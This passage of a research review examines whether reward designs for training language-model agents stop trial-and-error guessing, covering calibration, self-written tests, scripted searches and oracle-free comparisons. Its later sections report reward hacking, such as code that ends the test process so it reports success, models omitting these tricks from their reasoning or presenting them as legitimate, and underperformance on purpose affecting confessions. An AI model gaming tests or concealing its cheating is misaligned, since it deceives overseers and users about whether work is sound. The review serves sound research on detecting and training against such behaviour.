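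| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps, all tasks | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The large improvement in calibration means less than it seems to because, as Hathidara points out, much of it came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the trained agents.

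Training did make the agent's early confidence a better predictor of which tasks it could do. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. Confidence was somewhat predictive even at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. A controller could use it to hand a task to a person before the agent wastes time on it.

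Training didn't detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The evidence is limited because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the AUROC within a task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps of an attempt, but not over the whole attempt.

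The way GRPO groups attempts may explain why the agent mainly learned about tasks. When all six attempts at a task fail, they all train the agent to be less confident on that task, and the group has no successful attempt to compare them with. With a success rate of 20%, many groups will contain only failures.

Hathidara also trained models on recorded attempts from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Six ways of scoring confidence, including the Brier and log scores, gave similar results, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Each recording had a fixed outcome, so the model couldn't improve its confidence score by failing on purpose. In live training, where Tan and colleagues saw collapses, a model can do this, so the choice of score matters.

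The models are small and the tasks are simple simulations, and Hathidara trained the agents directly on the outcomes of whole attempts. None of these studies trained a model to state its confidence in single answers and then tested that confidence on long tasks, so we don't know whether the skill transfers.

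## Can a model satisfy these rewards and still be guessing?

A model can earn full reward under any of the four designs and still be guessing, because each reward covers only part of what the model does, and it can use trial and error in the rest. A submission limit restricts the answers it submits, a tool-call penalty discourages tool calls, hidden tests check the finished program, and a confidence reward scores a single number, the model's stated confidence.

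### Trying candidates in the reasoning text

None of the four designs limits how many candidates a policy may consider before it answers. But guessing in private differs from guessing with an oracle, because the policy has to pick the winner itself. Suppose each candidate has a chance p of being right, and the policy submits the first one that passes its own check. If the check passes every right candidate and a share f of the wrong ones, the chance that the submitted answer is right is:

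p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

For the guesser whose candidates are right 20% of the time, this gives:

| Wrong candidates that pass the policy's own check | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 100% (no real check) | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

Moving the search into the model's own reasoning may therefore be an improvement. A model with unlimited, unpenalized submissions to an oracle eventually finds the right answer, so it gains nothing by checking its candidates better. But if it has only one submission, a check that passes 10% of wrong candidates instead of 50% more than doubles its reward. If the check is sound, the answer is also justified, as it was for the student who found 3 by trying numbers in x³ + x = 30.

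There is little direct evidence on whether models trained with these rewards still guess. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) gave Japanese riddles to reasoning models and searched their reasoning for the accepted answers. In some cases a model wrote down the right answer but failed to recognize it, kept searching, and submitted a wrong one. The method counts any literal appearance of the answer, so these cases may include passing mentions. The study didn't compare models trained with different submission limits, so it doesn't show that a limit causes this kind of searching.

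Liu and colleagues looked at final answers instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with one answer per question, then allowed it five tries. When it failed all five, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. They trace this to training that concentrates probability on one answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five answers, two tries will match 20% of the time. If it puts 90% on a single answer, they will match at least 81% of the time.

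So training on single answers can remove a model's habit of visibly guessing. But a model that gives the same wrong answer five times doesn't have good grounds for that answer, and the count doesn't include the candidates it considered in its reasoning.

### Many trials in one tool call

A policy that can write scripts can reduce a penalty on tool calls by running many tests in one call. In the bill-splitting task, the guesser could write one script that applies 20 different edits in turn, runs the tests after each, and keeps the first edit that passes. At a penalty of 0.05 per call, its average reward would be 0.94, up from 0.75 when every test was a separate call. The solver earned the same 0.94 by testing one edit at a time.

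Training can change how a policy groups its actions into turns even when the reward doesn't target this. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer by clicking and typing. During training, its tool calls per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its runs became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss of performance. The agent mostly combined predictable steps, such as opening a menu and choosing "Export", and kept actions with uncertain results separate. This is sensible, but measuring effort in turns would overstate how much less the agent was doing.

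*Synthesize and Reward* avoids this problem by counting calls instead of turns, so three calls made at once count as three. But a script that runs tests in a loop still counts as one call. To catch that, a trainer would have to count the test runs or penalize computing time.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models that solve maths problems by running searches in short programs to test conjectures. In one example, the results led the model to construct a proof, but a model can also stop after the search, without constructing one.

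*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven commercial models with and without access to Python on competition problems where Python helps but can't supply the whole solution. In one case, a model derived the minimum of an expression step by step without Python. With Python, it searched numerically, found the same minimum, and left out the derivation.

Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But among correct answers, GPT-5 as a judge preferred the reasoning written without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. This gap is small, and it was reversed for two of the seven models. It generally grew with the number of Python calls, although harder problems may need more calls. The results show that scripts can replace reasoning, but they don't show that a penalty on calls makes this more common, because the study didn't involve training the models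 under such a penalty.

A scripted search can also be a full justification when it covers every case. For example, a program can settle a claim about three-digit numbers by checking all 900 of them, but checking the first million whole numbers isn't enough to settle a claim about all whole numbers.

### Checks that fit the answer

A policy can also write a test that its answer is bound to pass. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may fix the function for other lists and test it only on those, so the test passes even though the bug is still there.

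Submission limits and call penalties don't prevent such a test; at most, they slightly lower the reward for running it. Hidden tests lower the reward if the answer is wrong, and may have encouraged the better testing habits of Surge AI's model, but they don't grade the policy's own tests. A confidence reward penalizes a policy for relying on a bad check only when the answer is wrong.

Bad tests are common. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of model-written tests as correct if it exposes the original bug and passes with the reference fix. When a model wrote tests without further guidance, only 13% met this standard. With REAgent's method, the averages ranged from 23% to 46%, and the tests improved with more iterations. Some tests can't fail because they only print results. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes these print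 statements from assertions, which raise an error when a result is wrong.

Rewarding a model for checking wouldn't necessarily stop it from guessing. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that learn to make correctly formatted tool calls and give right answers without basing their reasoning on what the tools return. A reward for running tests could similarly teach a model to run them without using the results.

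### Training a model to write good tests

Tao and colleagues reward the quality of the tests instead. They train one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests and another to fix bugs. The test writer gets the bug report and the original code, but not the proposed fix. The repair model gets the test's output and can revise its fix up to five times, but can't change the test.

The test writer may submit up to five times until its test fails on the buggy code. This is trial and error, but the buggy code is also there when people use the model, so it doesn't need an answer key. During training, the researchers also run the test on the reference fix and on up to eight other fixes that they know to be right or wrong. The reward is:

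- −0.2 if the model submits no valid test
- 0 if the test passes on the buggy code or fails on the reference fix
- 0.2, 0.5 or 1 otherwise, depending on balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the right fixes that pass and the wrong fixes that fail. The reward is 0.2 below a balanced accuracy of 0.8, 0.5 from there up to 1, and 1 for a perfect score. (Tests that took many more turns to write than the shortest attempt at the same reward level earn half.)

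In the bill-splitting task, a test that splits 100 cents among three people fails on the old code and passes on a proper fix. Suppose the other fixes include four right ones and four wrong ones. The wrong ones are rounding up, rounding to the nearest cent, giving the extra cent to the last person, and the guesser's tenth edit. The four right fixes pass this test, but so does the tenth edit. The other three wrong fixes fail, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.75) ÷ 2, or 0.875, and the reward is 0.5. Adding a case with 101 cents catches the tenth edit and raises the reward to 1.

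The share of tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after the model imitated examples from a stronger model, then to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues then measured how many bugs the repair model fixed on SWE-bench Verified with different tests:

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Bugs fixed, untrained repair model | Bugs fixed, trained repair model |
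|---|---|---|---|
| No tests supplied | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests (an oracle) | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model were worse than no tests, because the repair model revised its work to satisfy wrong requirements. Tests from the trained model gave almost half the gain that the trained repair model got from the oracle. The comparison doesn't control for compute, and writing tests and revising fixes both use more of it.

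Narrow tests remain a problem for better models. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 85.7% of the bugs on SWE-bench Verified with its own tests, up from 81.5% without them. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks often require several behaviors, its own tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. The trained Qwen model, which learned on Python tasks, was also uneven in other languages, writing valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks but only 2.4% of Java tasks.

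The more likely a wrong answer is to fail a self-made check, the better passing that check justifies an answer. By the earlier formula, if an answer has a 50% chance of being right and passes a check that lets through 10% of wrong answers, the chance rises to 91%, but if the check lets through 90% of wrong answers, it rises only to 53%. A policy therefore needs to base its check on what the task requires, not on what its own code does, and it must not adjust the check when its answer fails.

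Separating the two models helps with both, but it doesn't guarantee a good test, because the models start from the same Qwen model and may misread a bug report in the same way. If they do, five rounds of revision amount to guessing and checking against the wrong test.

### Taking the oracle away from trained models

The most direct way to find out what a submission limit teaches is to train one model with retries and another without, then compare them with the oracle removed. A few teams have done this, with these results when the models got no feedback on their answers:

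| Model and task | Trained with one submission | Trained with retries, same reward for later success | Trained with retries, higher reward for early success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, maths (Chung and colleagues) | 42.3% | 45.6% | – |
| WebSeer 14B, HotpotQA | 67.3% | – | 70.9% |
| Qwen 35B, software bugs (Tao and colleagues) | 68.7% | 66.4% | 68.3% |

ReAPO, which counts every failed try against the policy, also beat training on single answers by about one to two points. Liu and colleagues trained models with one, five or ten tries and found that the models trained with retries did better even when they could answer only once, but they graph this result without giving the scores.

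Only Tao and colleagues compare all three rewards on one model. The model rewarded equally for fixing a bug on the first attempt or after feedback solved 2.3 percentage points fewer bugs without feedback than the model trained on single submissions. The difference is about 12 of the 500 tasks, averaged over three runs, and could partly be chance. Raising the reward for a first-attempt fix from 1 to 1.5 recovered most of the loss. With feedback from the trained test writer, the model scored 72.6% with this bonus, 71.4% without it, and 70.3% after single-submission training.

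These results don't support the idea that retries in training generally make a model dependent on its oracle, but they suggest that a trainer who allows retries should reward early success more. The size of the discount for later success may not matter much, though. When Liu and colleagues halved the reward with each further try, their model used only about 10% fewer tries than under a constant reward, with a similar success rate.

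All of these comparisons measure only accuracy, not how many candidates each version tried in its reasoning or how good its own checks were. The studies of call penalties kept the models' tools in place during testing, so they don't show what happens when a test suite is removed.

### Does the model admit it?

A model that guesses could still tell the user it guessed. Its reasoning text might show how it reached an answer, but models often leave even blatant cheating out of it.

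Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with a test program that they could trick. For example, a solution could end the test process before any check ran and have it report success. The researchers counted a hack as confirmed if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak test program, and failed a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the reasoning that came with each confirmed hack mentioned the trick:

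| Model | Admits the trick | Leaves it out | Presents it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The judge agreed with a human reader on 93% of 150 cases from the larger Qwen model. The reward depended on the format of the reasoning but not its content, so the training didn't penalize admissions. But the prompt asked for brief reasoning, so some omissions may only reflect brevity.

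In another experiment, the prompt described the tricks, and its wording had a large effect on disclosure. With neutral wording, the smaller Qwen model admitted 97.7% of its hacks. When the prompt prohibited the tricks, the model still used them but admitted none of its hacks, and it presented 21.6% of them as legitimate. After training with an even stronger warning, the same model could still identify these tricks as cheating when asked multiple-choice questions.

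These were small models using forbidden tricks, and models may be less likely to leave ordinary guesses out of their reasoning text. But anyone who reads that text to find out whether an answer was a guess still depends on the model disclosing it.

Penalizing visible signs of cheating can teach a model to conceal the cheating instead of stopping it. If a trainer penalizes the words "I'll just try another edit", the model can avoid the penalty by making the same edit without the words. If the trainer instead limits an action, such as submitting an answer, rewording the reasoning doesn't help, and the model has to submit less often. It may then move its search into its reasoning, but the limit gives it no incentive to hide the search there.

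### Paying for an honest account

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure without penalizing what the model discloses. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubts or judgment calls. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession's score does not change the reward for the answer. A model that tricks a test can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get an additional reward for admitting the trick.

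*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess honestly even if it can fool both the grader of its answer and the judge of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward for the answer on average. If lying in the confession also works half the time, but the judge accepts an honest admission more often than that, telling the truth earns more reward for the confession. Admitting a trick is usually easy because the model can point to it.

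OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet the confessions came to report nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so if the model broke instructions in 20% of them, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported. Barak and colleagues also found that training made confessions of bad behavior more explicit overall, but less so in tests where the model deliberately underperformed.

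Confessions, like confidence rewards, can reveal guessing without preventing it. What they reveal depends on what the trainer asks. A model that makes ten blind edits and then runs tests it is allowed to run has broken no instruction, so an honest report on whether it followed its instructions could leave out the guessing. The trainer would have to ask how the model found its answer and which errors its checks could have caught.

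Even then, a model can report only the mistakes it recognizes. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model hadn't noticed. An agent that forgot about empty lists when it wrote both the fix and the test could honestly report that the fix had passed the test.
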